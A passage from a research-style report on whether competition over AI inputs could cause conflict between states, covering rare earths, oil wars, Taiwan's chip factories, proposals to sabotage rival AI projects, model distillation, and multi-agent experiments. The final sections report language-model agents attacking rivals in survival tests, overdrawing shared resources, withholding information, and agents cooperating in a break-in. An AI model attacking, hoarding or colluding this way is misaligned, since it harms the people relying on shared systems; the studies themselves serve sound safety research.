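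Import figures cannot rule out an embargo, however. Cargo that left China before the order would have kept arriving for some time, and customs officials can hold up shipments without written instructions. Japanese traders reported that Chinese ports were holding their goods, in some cases until November. An informal slowdown that only some officials enforced would fit both the traders' reports and the uneven figures. Even if China did hold back rare earths, that may not be why Japan released the captain, since China had also broken off high-level contacts and detained four Japanese employees of a construction company.

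The quotas and the fear of another cutoff drove the prices of many rare earths to several times their earlier level by mid-2011. Prices then fell as manufacturers used less and mines opened elsewhere. A Japanese state agency and a trading house put $250 million into Lynas, an Australian producer, and over the following decade China's share of Japan's rare earth imports fell from around 90 to around 60 per cent. The United States, the European Union and Japan won a case against the quotas at the World Trade Organization in 2014, and China abolished them the next year.

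But lower prices also hurt the new suppliers. Molycorp, which had reopened the main American mine, went bankrupt in 2015. Japan had adapted well enough to have no reason to use force, but fifteen years after the dispute the world still depended on China so much that the 2025 controls caused a shortage of magnets. The dispute began over a collision near contested islands, and rare earths were at most a means of pressure in it. It therefore supports the fourth premise's claim about coercion but provides little evidence about its claim on force.

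### Research on oil and water

Oil is a good test of whether states fight for an input they badly need. Modern armies cannot move without it, and few countries have much of it. *The Exaggerated Threat of Oil Wars* (Meierding, 2020) summarises a study of every conflict between 1912 and 2010 over territory with known or suspected oil or gas. There were 180, from brief border violations to the world wars. A state started fighting to get the oil in only about 20, and those clashes were short and mostly without deaths. None grew into a larger war.

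Meierding's explanation is that conquest costs more than the oil is worth. The invader has to fight its way in, may damage the wells, and then has to control a hostile population. Other states may respond with sanctions or force, and foreign companies will not invest in seized oil fields. Buying oil is usually cheaper. *Petro-Myths and Petro-Realities*, the conclusion of Meierding's book *The Oil Wars Myth* (2020), adds a warning that applies closely to AI. If governments believe that others will fight for resources, they may hoard supplies and restrict trade until some state really cannot buy what it needs.

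This count depends on a strict definition of an oil war. Meierding excludes Iraq's 1990 invasion of Kuwait, arguing that Saddam Hussein feared the United States was trying to overthrow him and saw Kuwait's oil as a way to survive. The definition also excludes Japan's 1941 attack on the Dutch East Indies, because Japan wanted the oil for a war it was already fighting in China. But Japan's case looks different if we consider whether it would have attacked without the shortage. The United States had supplied about 80 per cent of Japan's oil and cut it off in the summer of 1941. Without the cutoff, Japan might not have attacked that December, and its attack brought the United States into the war.

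The 1941 oil embargo on Japan is the most worrying precedent for export controls on chips. The resemblance is limited because China is not fighting a war that it would lose within months without AI chips, and it can still buy, rent or make some. A complete cutoff during a war over something else would be much closer to Japan's situation.

Jeff Colgan, another political scientist, considers oil a leading cause of war, but like Meierding, he thinks people often exaggerate the role of seizing oil fields. *Oil, Conflict, and U.S. National Interests* (Colgan 2013) links between a quarter and a half of the wars between states since 1973 to oil. The estimate covers eight ways in which oil can contribute to war, and the seizure of oil fields is only one of them. Another is that oil revenue protects aggressive leaders from opposition at home, which frees them to take risks abroad.

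An earlier statistical study by Colgan, reported by Levi in *Why Are Oil Producing States Prone To War?*, compared states that get at least a tenth of their income from oil with other states. Oil states were 56 per cent more likely to be in a war and 94 per cent more likely to start one. If the main problem were other states trying to seize oil, one would expect oil states to be attacked more than they attack. Governments with oil that had come to power by revolution were 249 per cent more likely to start a conflict than governments with no revolutionary origins. That last result may rest on only two countries. According to Kikuta (2026), in *Claimability in International Relations*, Jang and Smith showed in 2021 that Iran and Iraq account for it.

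Oil money protects a ruler because it flows to the government with little help from the population. Income from chips and AI mostly lacks this effect because it depends on skilled workers, private companies and foreign customers. Colgan's explanation for the 1991 war against Iraq, that the United States fought partly to keep one state from dominating the oil market, applies more easily to chips. The United States might likewise fight to keep a rival from controlling most of the world's advanced chips.

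The location of oil also matters. In *The Geography of Interstate Resource Wars* (2015), Francesco Caselli, Massimo Morelli and Dominic Rohner compared the distance of oil fields from the borders between neighbouring states with the record of conflict since the Second World War. When only one neighbour had oil and it was right at the border, conflict was about three times as likely as between neighbours without oil, but it was scarcely more likely when the oil was far from the border. This fits Meierding's emphasis on costs, because an invader needs to take and hold less land to reach oil near the border. But states may have drawn their borders where they did because of oil or past wars, so the oil's location may not fully explain the difference.

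Kikuta avoided part of that problem by comparing places where companies found oil or gas with places where they drilled and found none, before and after the discovery, using records of more than 600,000 exploratory wells. Companies choose where to drill, but for a given number of exploratory wells, whether they find a giant field is largely luck. Discoveries had no significant effect on military conflict overall, but in areas that more than one state could claim under international norms, they raised its likelihood by 11.69 percentage points, and the effect lasted for decades. Military conflict here includes threats and shows of force, so the result does not contradict Meierding's finding that states seldom fight major wars for oil.

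The discoveries in contested areas did not increase fuel production or government revenue, but the states involved did build up their armed forces. One likely reason production did not rise is that nobody wants to pay for an expensive platform that a rival could destroy. Kikuta also suggests that people come to see a field as part of the nation's wealth, which makes it harder for their government to share.

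Water disputes are even less violent. The geographer Aaron Wolf searched a catalogue of 412 international crises between 1918 and 1994, added cases from other sources, and found seven skirmishes over water and no wars. *International Waters: Identifying Basins at Risk* (2003), by Wolf, Shira Yoffe and Mark Giordano, describes a database of 1,831 dealings between states over shared rivers from 1948 to 1999. Of these, 1,228 were cooperative and 507 involved conflict, most of it verbal. Only 37 involved violence, 30 of them between Israel and its neighbours. Upstream and downstream states have to deal with each other year after year, and a war would not change the river's course. Demand for cooling water from data centres adds little to these disputes and is unlikely to make them more violent.

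All of this research concerns resources found in the ground or in rivers, so it cannot show that states will be equally restrained about an input that governments believe will decide which of them is strongest. However, people once had good reasons to believe much the same about oil.

### Taiwan's chip factories

The leading manufacturer of AI chips has most of its advanced factories in Taiwan, which China claims. No other state claims the Dutch town where ASML builds its chipmaking machines, or the land under Virginia's data centres. If Kikuta's finding about contested areas holds for chips as well as for fuel, conflict is more likely over Taiwan than over the other two places.

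A chip factory is much harder to seize and use than an oil field. In 1991 retreating Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 Kuwaiti oil wells. Firefighters put out the last fire that November, and about two years later Kuwait was pumping as much oil as before the war, because the oil was still in the ground. Almost all of a chip factory's value lies in its machines, which shelling, a power cut or dust can ruin, and in the people who know how to run them. In early 2019 a single batch of impure chemicals spoiled enough silicon wafers to cost TSMC about $550 million in sales. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN in 2022 that nobody could control the company by force, because its factories would stop without constant contact with suppliers of materials, software and spare parts in Europe, Japan and the United States. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML and TSMC could also shut down the most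 advanced machines remotely.

Scholars have argued for decades about whether conquerors benefit from seizing industry. Peter Liberman's *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996) showed that Nazi Germany extracted a great deal from the factories of occupied Western Europe because frightened workers kept producing. Stephen Brooks replied in *Producing Security* (2005) that modern high-technology companies spread their production over many countries, so an invader captures only part of the process. TSMC fits Brooks's description unusually well. By invading Taiwan, China might still gain some machines to study and some engineers willing to work for it, but these would be worth far less than a working TSMC.

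Some people in China have nevertheless described TSMC as worth seizing. In 2022 Chen Wenling, chief economist of a Chinese state-backed research centre, said that China must seize the company if the West imposed sanctions on China like those against Russia. There is little sign that this is government policy.

Others argue that the factories protect Taiwan, and call them a "silicon shield". In their view, a war would deprive China of a source of chips and harm the rest of the world so much that other countries would have reason to prevent it. Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cost about $10 trillion, a tenth of the world's annual output, with much of that coming from the loss of chips. In Fearon's model, losses on that scale widen the bargaining range. In *Broken Nest* (2021), Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed that Taiwan strengthen the effect by threatening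 to destroy TSMC's factories itself if China invaded. Taiwanese officials have rejected the idea, partly because they think the factories would stop working after an invasion anyway.

David Sacks argued in *Will China's Reliance on Taiwanese Chips Prevent a War?* (2023) that chips would not decide whether Beijing invades Taiwan, because China's leaders want the island for political and strategic reasons. A government prepared to accept the deaths, sanctions and possible nuclear escalation of an invasion would be unlikely to call it off over chips. This seems right about the decision to invade, though the chip factories may still affect whether other countries defend Taiwan.

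American export controls have probably weakened the protection Taiwan gets from making chips that China needs. In late 2024 TSMC told Chinese designers of AI chips that it would stop making their most advanced products. China therefore has less to lose if those production lines are destroyed, while American companies would lose the source of most of their AI chips. A Chinese government that thought AI would decide the contest with the United States might even welcome the destruction. China would still lose the many ordinary chips it buys from Taiwan, along with much of its foreign trade. Chinese AI companies are also only months behind American ones, which reduces what China would gain by wrecking an industry on which both countries rely.

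As TSMC builds more factories in Arizona, the United States will depend less on Taiwan and may have less reason to defend it. China will also need Taiwanese chips less if its own industry catches up. Both trends give Beijing a reason to delay any attack on Taiwan, unless it expects the United States to gain a decisive lead in AI first.

China could also blockade Taiwan, which could leave the factories intact. Taiwan imports more than 95 per cent of its energy and in recent years has stored only enough natural gas for about 11 days, so a blockade could force TSMC to stop production. China could then offer to let the tankers through in return for political concessions. This would be closer than an invasion to how states have used oil and rare earths as leverage, but a blockade is still a use of force, and the United States might try to break it.

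## Sabotage and theft to stop a rival's AI

A state that fears a rival's AI can hack into the rival's laboratories and copy or damage what it finds, without seizing chip factories or blockading an island. The race for AI could therefore lead to cyber operations even between states that have all the chips and minerals they need.

The commitment problem gives a state a motive to sabotage a rival's AI project. In the earlier example, A's growing strength cut what B could count on from 40 to 10 a year. If that strength comes from an AI project, delaying the project by a year is worth 30 to B. Suppose a cyber operation costs B 1 and has a one-in-five chance of causing the delay. B's expected gain is 0.2 × 30 − 1 = 5. A missile strike that was certain to work would still be a mistake if it led to a war that cost B 50. A 10 per cent chance of the cyber operation starting the same war would cancel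 its expected gain, since 0.1 × 50 = 5. On these numbers, B's decision depends mainly on how A is likely to respond.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a formal model to show why a state in an AI race might think it unsafe to wait. In a nuclear standoff, a state strikes first only if winning is worth more than (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*. Here *π* is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before the enemy can launch them, *D* is the damage from retaliation if that fails, and *I* is the cost of attacking. With *D* at 1,000, *I* at 10 and a 10 per cent chance of success, winning would have to be worth more than 9,100. In the model's race to AGI, the loser is left with almost nothing, cannot retaliate, and also suffers if the winner loses control of its AI.

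That result assumes that AGI brings complete dominance, which Fearon disputes in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. He accepts that a very capable AI system might disable the communications that control nuclear weapons, but he expects the damage to be temporary and thinks states could isolate those communications from outside networks more strictly than they do now.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

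The best-known plan for managing the temptation to sabotage is *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI before he joined Meta. They expect states to sabotage any project that seems about to give a rival dominance through superintelligence. If every state knows this, they argue, none will attempt such a project. They call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

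The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power holds back because the other could still destroy it after being attacked. Under MAIM, as Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) explain in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a state threatens to stop a rival's AI project before it is finished, rather than to retaliate after an attack. The threat can therefore work even if the rival would never learn who carried it out.

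Sabotage would proceed in steps to give the rival a chance to back down. A state might begin by secretly corrupting a training run, then launch open cyberattacks, then bomb data centres, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. The plan also calls for inspections, talks about what would trigger an attack, and data centres located far from cities so that attacks on them would kill fewer people.

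Governments are likely to resort to such sabotage and theft only if they believe that superintelligence would bring dominance. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), gives about a 70 per cent chance that China will come to believe this about American AI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make preventive war less likely. They also quote President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", but he could believe that about markets without expecting AI that could disarm China.

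Even if governments believe it, MAIM works only if they can see a rival's progress, disable the project without starting a wider war, and roughly agree on what would provoke an attack.

### Seeing a rival's progress

Advanced AI needs data centres that are hard to hide, and Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most laboratories as lax. They conclude that a capable intelligence service can monitor a rival's work.

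Jason Ross Arnold disagrees in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025). A government can count chips and data centres, but progress may come from a new algorithm that nobody outside the laboratory knows about. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a strong model that had cost much less than its American competitors. Arnold fears that a state might see its rival stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and attack by mistake, or might miss a real breakthrough. If breakthroughs can come quickly, fear of missing one makes a false alarm more likely.

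Kaplan has said that outsiders usually overestimated the computing power behind Claude, which supports Arnold's argument. If analysts cannot estimate computing power accurately for a company that sells its models to the public, they will find it harder still for a secret programme. Spies inside a laboratory could make better estimates, but they would also be in a good position to steal its methods, and the laboratory could not tell which of the two they intended.

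Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility is dangerous but blame it on the race for superintelligence, since states would see just as little without MAIM and would have fewer agreed ways to respond. They add that the threat of sabotage gives a state leverage to demand inspections. In *Refining MAIM*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis finds this circular, because a state must be able to tell when its rival has gone too far before it can make the threat, and it would need the inspections to tell. Hendrycks and Khoja's reply shows that MAIM did not create the uncertainty, but not that deterrence can work despite it.

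### Disabling a project

People who argue that sabotage would work point to how concentrated advanced AI development is. It requires billions of dollars' worth of chips, housed in buildings that give off too much heat to fit easily underground. A powerful state could also block the supply chains for those chips for months or years.

Abecassis expects sabotage to delay a project without stopping it. Developers watch a model's performance throughout training, so they would probably notice interference and could restart from an earlier saved copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. AI chips are spread across many sites and owners, and operators could cut the power before an attack reached all the chips. In exercises where people play the American and Chinese governments, both sides commonly sabotage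 each other and continue developing AI more slowly. Abecassis had not seen an exercise in which sabotage ended AI development, though such exercises reflect what their designers and players already believe.

Bombing has similar limits. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. After Iran's strikes in the Gulf, Amazon's customers moved their work elsewhere.

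Michael Mazarr, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller of RAND, an American policy research organisation, argued in an earlier critique that a state loses much the same thing by giving up its project as by having it sabotaged, so it might as well go ahead. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that protecting a project against sabotage is expensive, so the threat slows the race even if nobody carries it out. The threat could also steer developers away from the methods most likely to provoke an attack.

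Delay could also matter more than Abecassis allows. The best Chinese open-weight model is only about three months behind, so an operation that delayed the leader by that long could remove most of its visible lead. However, the attacker would probably have to repeat the operation, and the victim would learn from each attack what to protect.

Better security could make it harder to deter rivals through sabotage. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, favours deterrence over racing but warns that if projects become secure against hackers and saboteurs, the threat of missiles will be the only deterrent left. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), security has to fall within a narrow range, good enough to stop criminals and terrorists from stealing a model but weak enough for rival states to watch the project and damage it. A company that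 improves its defences against thieves could unintentionally upset this balance.

### Avoiding a wider war

Sabotage is a less destructive alternative to war only if the victim does not respond with force. Wildeford and Delaney's main doubt, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, is whether a state would dare to carry out a threat of sabotage. In 2018 the United States declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. The United States could encourage that choice by promising massive retaliation and hiding how far its AI had advanced.

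Rendall and colleagues also find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. But they think either country might risk war if the other's AI were clearly improving itself very quickly, as the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the state trying to dominate everyone else is the aggressor, and that opinion about what counts as self-defence will change as the danger becomes clearer. They compare MAIM to the American campaign against Iran's nuclear programme. That comparison is not reassuring, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and the campaign still went well beyond sabotage when American aircraft bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025.

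Secrecy can raise or lower the risk of conflict. Mueller notes in the 2025 collection that a state cannot easily threaten to punish sabotage if it may never learn who was responsible, which makes covert operations more tempting. Secrecy could also lead a government to mistake an ordinary fault for an attack, especially in a crisis. Rendall and colleagues add that if one side has secretly entered the other's military networks, both may go into a confrontation expecting to win. Fearon suggests that secrecy could instead make leaders more cautious, because those who suspect that an enemy has penetrated their systems will have less confidence in any complicated military operation.

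### What would provoke an attack

Hendrycks and his co-authors propose a threshold they call an intelligence recursion, in which many AI systems design the next generation of AI without people. They distinguish this from research in which AI only assists.

Laboratories may move towards recursive self-improvement gradually. Wildeford and Delaney compare this to slicing a salami, since no single step seems worth a war. Anthropic's use of AI to speed up its own research shows how far a company can go without reaching an obvious threshold. Abecassis says that once recursion begins, it may be too late to react. A government could draw the line earlier, but a model that is better at writing ordinary software is usually better at AI research too, so an earlier line would forbid useful products. Abecassis would prefer to limit the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data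 centres, which is easier to monitor but gives up some of AI's benefits.

Researchers who work closer to the American government see the same gap. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) of Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, find it unclear what each state would refuse to tolerate. They warn that a lead of only several months could provoke strikes on AI infrastructure.

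Hendrycks and Khoja say that most forecasts expect AI's recursive self-improvement to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. They also argue that a vague threat can still deter. American generals have never defined exactly which cyberattack on critical infrastructure would bring a nuclear response, and no attacker has shut down the country's power grid. But everyone would notice a blackout, while two governments could disagree for months about whether AI was running a laboratory's research, even with honest inspectors.

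### Resilience instead of sabotage

MAIM requires AI projects to stay vulnerable, but Mazarr wants them protected because he fears that two states watching each other for an excuse to attack would end up on a "hair-trigger". He proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI. Each would watch the other closely, avoid falling far behind, and protect its data centres and the rest of society well enough that a surprise attack would achieve little. Frelinger and Mueller also recommend that the United States make the AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons.

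Patell and Guest (2026) suggest in *Demonstrating Restraint* that the United States could make an attack less likely by showing that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other states. They argue that this may matter even if AI cannot provide the advantage rivals fear, as long as rivals believe it can. But such promises face the commitment problem, because a later government could break them.

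Mazarr argues that such a moment is unlikely to come. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, at different times in different fields, and to take years to change factories and armies. If he is right, power will shift slowly enough for the two states to keep adjusting their bargain, as in the later result by Fearon that Powell reports. If AI research suddenly speeds up instead, a state whose rival has a well-protected laboratory would have to choose between accepting defeat and using missiles. Someone who expects a sudden jump in AI therefore has a much stronger reason to keep AI projects vulnerable than someone who expects steady progress.

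### Theft of designs and laboratory secrets

In the clearest proven case of AI espionage, a San Francisco jury convicted Google engineer Linwei Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. Ding had copied thousands of pages about Google's AI chips and the software that links them into supercomputers, while working with two technology companies in China. Under American law, economic espionage requires the thief to intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government. Prosecutors do not have to show that the government asked for it, so the verdict does not establish that China directed Ding.

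Other thefts targeted the chip industry. In 2020 the Taiwanese security company CyCraft reported that hackers it linked to China had broken into at least seven Taiwanese chip companies and stolen source code and chip designs. In July 2025 a Dutch court sentenced a Russian former employee of ASML to three years in prison for passing information about chip manufacturing to a contact in Russia.

So far, there is less evidence of state involvement in break-ins at AI laboratories. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and taken details about the company's technology from employees' discussions. OpenAI's executives believed the hacker was a private individual. Later in 2024, OpenAI said that a group it suspected was based in China had sent its employees emails carrying malicious software, and that its security systems had blocked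 the emails.

None of these cases involved the weights of a leading model, which would let a thief run the model. Wildeford and Delaney thought in 2025 that China could very likely steal a model if it wanted to, which they saw as a reason to doubt that any country could keep a large lead. Being able to steal a model also gives the weaker state a reason to prefer theft to sabotage, since a stolen model helps it catch up and is useful even if the feared shift in power never comes.

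States stole industrial secrets long before they competed over AI, and chip designs would be valuable even without it. AI is probably a better explanation for why spies now want these secrets than for why states spy on technology companies at all.

### Copying models by querying them

A company can copy some of a model's abilities without breaking into its developer's systems. It sends the model many questions and trains its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. Developers often distill their own models, but many forbid competitors from doing so.

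OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had used its models in this way. In April a committee of the US House of Representatives called it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had copied American models through unlawful distillation. DeepSeek later said that it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's answers, though the web pages it trained on contained some of them. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That April the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Chinese entities of industrial-scale distillation.

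These remain accusations. The companies that made them have records of who used their services, which makes the claims more credible, but they have not published enough for outsiders to check the claims fully. The accusations are against companies, not the Chinese government. It is doubtful whether distillation counts as a cyber operation, since the accused companies allegedly broke the rules of a service open to paying customers. Distillation matters to relations between states mainly because American officials treat it as theft by a rival, which gives them another argument for restricting China's access to chips and models.

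### The lack of confirmed sabotage

There is no public evidence that any state has sabotaged another's AI project. Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centres do not seem to have been meant to stop one. American export controls are meant to slow China's progress, but they withhold goods rather than damage anything inside China.

In 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with a research team's model training, then sued the intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. The case shows that one person can sabotage AI training, though a foreign agency would first have to obtain the access the intern already had.

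States may have held back from sabotage because they do not yet see a rival's AI as a serious enough threat, or because they fear retaliation. They may also have entered laboratories' networks and be saving that access for a crisis. Or sabotage may already have happened unnoticed. Training runs often fail for ordinary reasons, and if an attacker made a model slightly worse, its developers could blame their own ideas. The public record does not show which of these explanations apply, so it is weak evidence that states would hold back if they came to fear a sudden shift in power.

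## How AI agents behave when they share a scarce resource

A government would have to decide to sabotage a rival's AI project, but AI agents that run reservoirs, power grids or data centres for different countries could become rivals without such a decision if they draw on the same supply. Researchers have tested whether agents become rivals in this situation, usually by giving a small group of them a resource to share without instructing them to fight.

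*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) classifies failures in groups of AI agents by the agents' goals. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to coordinate their actions, as when two self-driving cars each wait for the other. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate. In collusion, agents cooperate where people want them to compete, for instance by keeping prices high. Unwanted cooperation can also happen outside markets, as when OpenAI's agents cooperated in a break-in.

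Hammond and his co-authors also list seven conditions that make these failures more likely. Two of them, private information and the difficulty of making credible promises, are Fearon's two main explanations for war. The others are errors that spread through a network, competition that rewards undesirable behaviour, feedback loops between agents that adapt to one another, goals or abilities that only the group has, and new opportunities for attackers to exploit groups of agents.

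### Attacks when food is scarce

The best-known early experiment is DeepMind's Gathering game, from *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017). Two agents collected apples in a simple video game. Each apple earned a point and grew back after a delay. An agent could also fire a beam at the other, and two hits removed the other from the game for a while but earned no points. The agents learned the game from scratch by trial and error over 40 million steps.

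When apples grew back quickly, the agents learned to leave each other mostly alone. When apples were scarce and a hit kept the rival away for a long time, they learned to fire often, because an agent on its own could take everything. The agents had two incentives to attack, which were greed for the other's apples and fear of losing out to a rival that fired when they never did. Most of the dilemmas they faced were prisoner's dilemmas, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither attacks than if both do.

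Agents that gave more weight to future rewards attacked more, because the benefit of removing a rival comes later. Agents with larger neural networks also attacked more in Gathering, but they cooperated more in a companion game called Wolfpack, where two wolves earned more by catching their prey together. Leibo and his co-authors' explanation is that larger networks helped agents learn the harder skill in each game. In Gathering, aiming a beam at a moving rival is harder than picking apples, and in Wolfpack, hunting together is harder than hunting alone.

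The designers did not tell these agents to fight, but they gave them a weapon and a situation in which using it was advantageous. The agents had also learned only from the game. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about sharing, law and war, so they might behave better, or they might have learned bad behavior from people.

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) reports a comparable test of language models that were given no goal. The agents lived on a grid, used up energy every turn and died when it ran out. They could gather food, share energy, reproduce or attack. In the harshest version, two agents started side by side with little energy and no food on the grid. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3 per cent of trials and two Gemini models in 50 per cent, while the Claude and GPT-4.1 models never did. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy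 in 83.3 per cent of trials.

These figures are weak evidence of a survival instinct. They are all multiples of one sixth, so each model probably had only about six trials. When the prompt described the situation as a game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7 per cent. If a small change of wording makes that much difference, it is hard to predict from these results how a model would run a real reservoir.

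### Overuse of a shared stock

Agents can also ruin a resource without attacking anyone, by taking too much of it. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this competitive resource overreach. Each agent's demand makes sense on its own, but together the demands exceed the supply, even though another division would have worked.

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, studied how AI agents share a limited resource, using a simulation called GovSim. Five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. After each month's catch the remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit, so the agents can catch 50 tons a month between them, or 10 each, indefinitely. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it never recovers. Each agent chooses its catch privately, then sees what the others took and can discuss it with them. Two other versions use the same mathematics,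 but the agents graze sheep on a common pasture or run factories that pollute a river.

The best of the 15 models, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for the full 12 months in 8 of 15 runs. Most of the smaller models used it up in the first month. Conversation, most of it negotiation, reduced overuse by 21 per cent. The agents also did better when the researchers prompted them to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did. When a greedy newcomer joined, GPT-4o succeeded in only 5 of 15 runs, although in at least one run the others persuaded the newcomer to take less.

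Piatti and colleagues attribute agents' failure to sustain a shared resource to poor foresight. Models that were better at forming beliefs about the other agents kept the resource going for longer, so stronger models should do better. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) supports this expectation, since the resource collapsed early under its smaller models, while some larger ones settled on more cautious habits.

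Newer models can still overuse a shared resource. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had four copies of one model act as electricity users sharing a reserve that refills over time. Each was told to keep its own power on. The instructions did not mention protecting the reserve, and the agents could not communicate. The researchers tested one model each from the GPT, Gemini and Grok families. All three kept the reserve healthy when demand did not exceed its maximum refill rate. When demand was 20 per cent above that rate, all three drew too much. By the fifth to seventh round, the reserve had fallen below the level at which it refilled fastest, and the agents had less power later.

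According to the researchers' calculations, even selfish users in this experiment would have preserved the reserve if they valued service in the next round at 95 per cent of service in the current one, but the agents behaved as if they were less patient than that. This differs somewhat from the "tragedy of the commons" that the ecologist Garrett Hardin made famous in 1968, in which each user gains by taking more because the others bear most of the damage. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom later showed that communities often avoid this tragedy by watching one another and punishing overuse, but the users in this experiment should not have needed such rules.

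Greater patience would therefore have helped here, but in Gathering it made the agents more aggressive because they could drive each other away and take all the apples. The electricity users could take too much, but they could not shut each other out. An AI agent that plans further ahead may be safer with a shared reservoir, but only if it cannot disable the other country's pumps.

Scarcity does not always make agents do worse. In *The Energy Society* (2026), agents earn energy by doing jobs, and one experiment cut the number of jobs per round from 12 to 6. The larger models dropped out sooner on average, but the three small ones stayed active throughout. Two agents earned more per unit of energy spent, possibly because a shorter list made good jobs easier to find.

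### Whether more capable agents do worse as a group

Some researchers have found that more capable models are worse at sharing a scarce resource. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) had groups of three or four agents repeatedly decide whether to draw on a supply that could serve only one or two of them. Groups of larger models overloaded it 72.5 per cent of the time and groups of smaller models 53.8 per cent. If the agents had each flipped a suitably weighted coin instead, they would have overloaded it between 26 and 31 per cent of the time. Agents that reason alike from the same history reach the same conclusion, so they all draw on the supply or all hold back. Other conditions also varied between the runs, so the difference between larger and smaller models may not be due to size alone.

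In a related experiment, *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) found that more sophisticated groups of seven agents caused more overloads when the supply could serve fewer than about half of them, and fewer when it could serve more. But the models were tiny by current standards, and separate software turned their predictions into decisions, so the result may not carry over to agents that reason about what to do.

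Reasoning can make agents less generous. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave seven agents 20 tokens each per round to keep or contribute to a common fund. The fund multiplied the contributions by 1.6 and divided the result equally among its members. In a fund with seven members, each token returned only 1.6 / 7 = 0.23 tokens to the agent that contributed it, so a selfish agent would contribute nothing. Llama-3.3-70B, an ordinary language model, contributed 18.7 tokens on average. OpenAI's o1-mini, which reasons step by step before answering, contributed 5.4. The o1-mini agents also earned less, about 40 tokens a round compared with 47 for Llama.

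*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested whether AI agents cooperate when they have no incentive to be selfish. Ten agents needed pieces of information that the others held. They lost nothing by sharing, and each was instructed to maximise the group's earnings. OpenAI's o3 achieved 17 per cent of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini achieved 50 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Pro 79 per cent. When software answered every request automatically, o3 reached 95 per cent, which shows that its agents could do the work but had failed to help one another. Across the eight models tested, general capability barely predicted how well a group performed. A small bonus for sharing improved the results of the models that had been withholding information.

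Other models cooperate readily but do not adjust to their situation. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) gave six agents 40 units each and let them pay into a shared fund over ten rounds. If the total fell short of 120, the agents risked losing everything they had kept. Four of the five models paid roughly their fair share of 20 units whenever there was any risk of loss. But when a group mixed two models, a single agent that stopped paying in the last round could make the group miss a target it would otherwise have reached. Two countries may well use different models, so the mixed groups are probably the better guide to how their agents would behave.

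Competition could also change which agents people use. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had models write strategies for three games, including one about a shared natural resource, under either selfish or public-spirited instructions. They then simulated a population of users who tended to copy whoever was earning most. In larger groups, selfish strategies took over and everyone did badly. Governments that compare their AI managers only by how much water or power each one secures might gradually come to favor selfish ones too.

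Stronger models did better in GovSim and worse in Mori and Johnson's test, and model strength made no difference in Yadav's. These experiments therefore do not support a general rule that stronger models are worse for the group. The incentives, the chance to communicate and the particular model seem to matter more.

### Conflicting orders on one server

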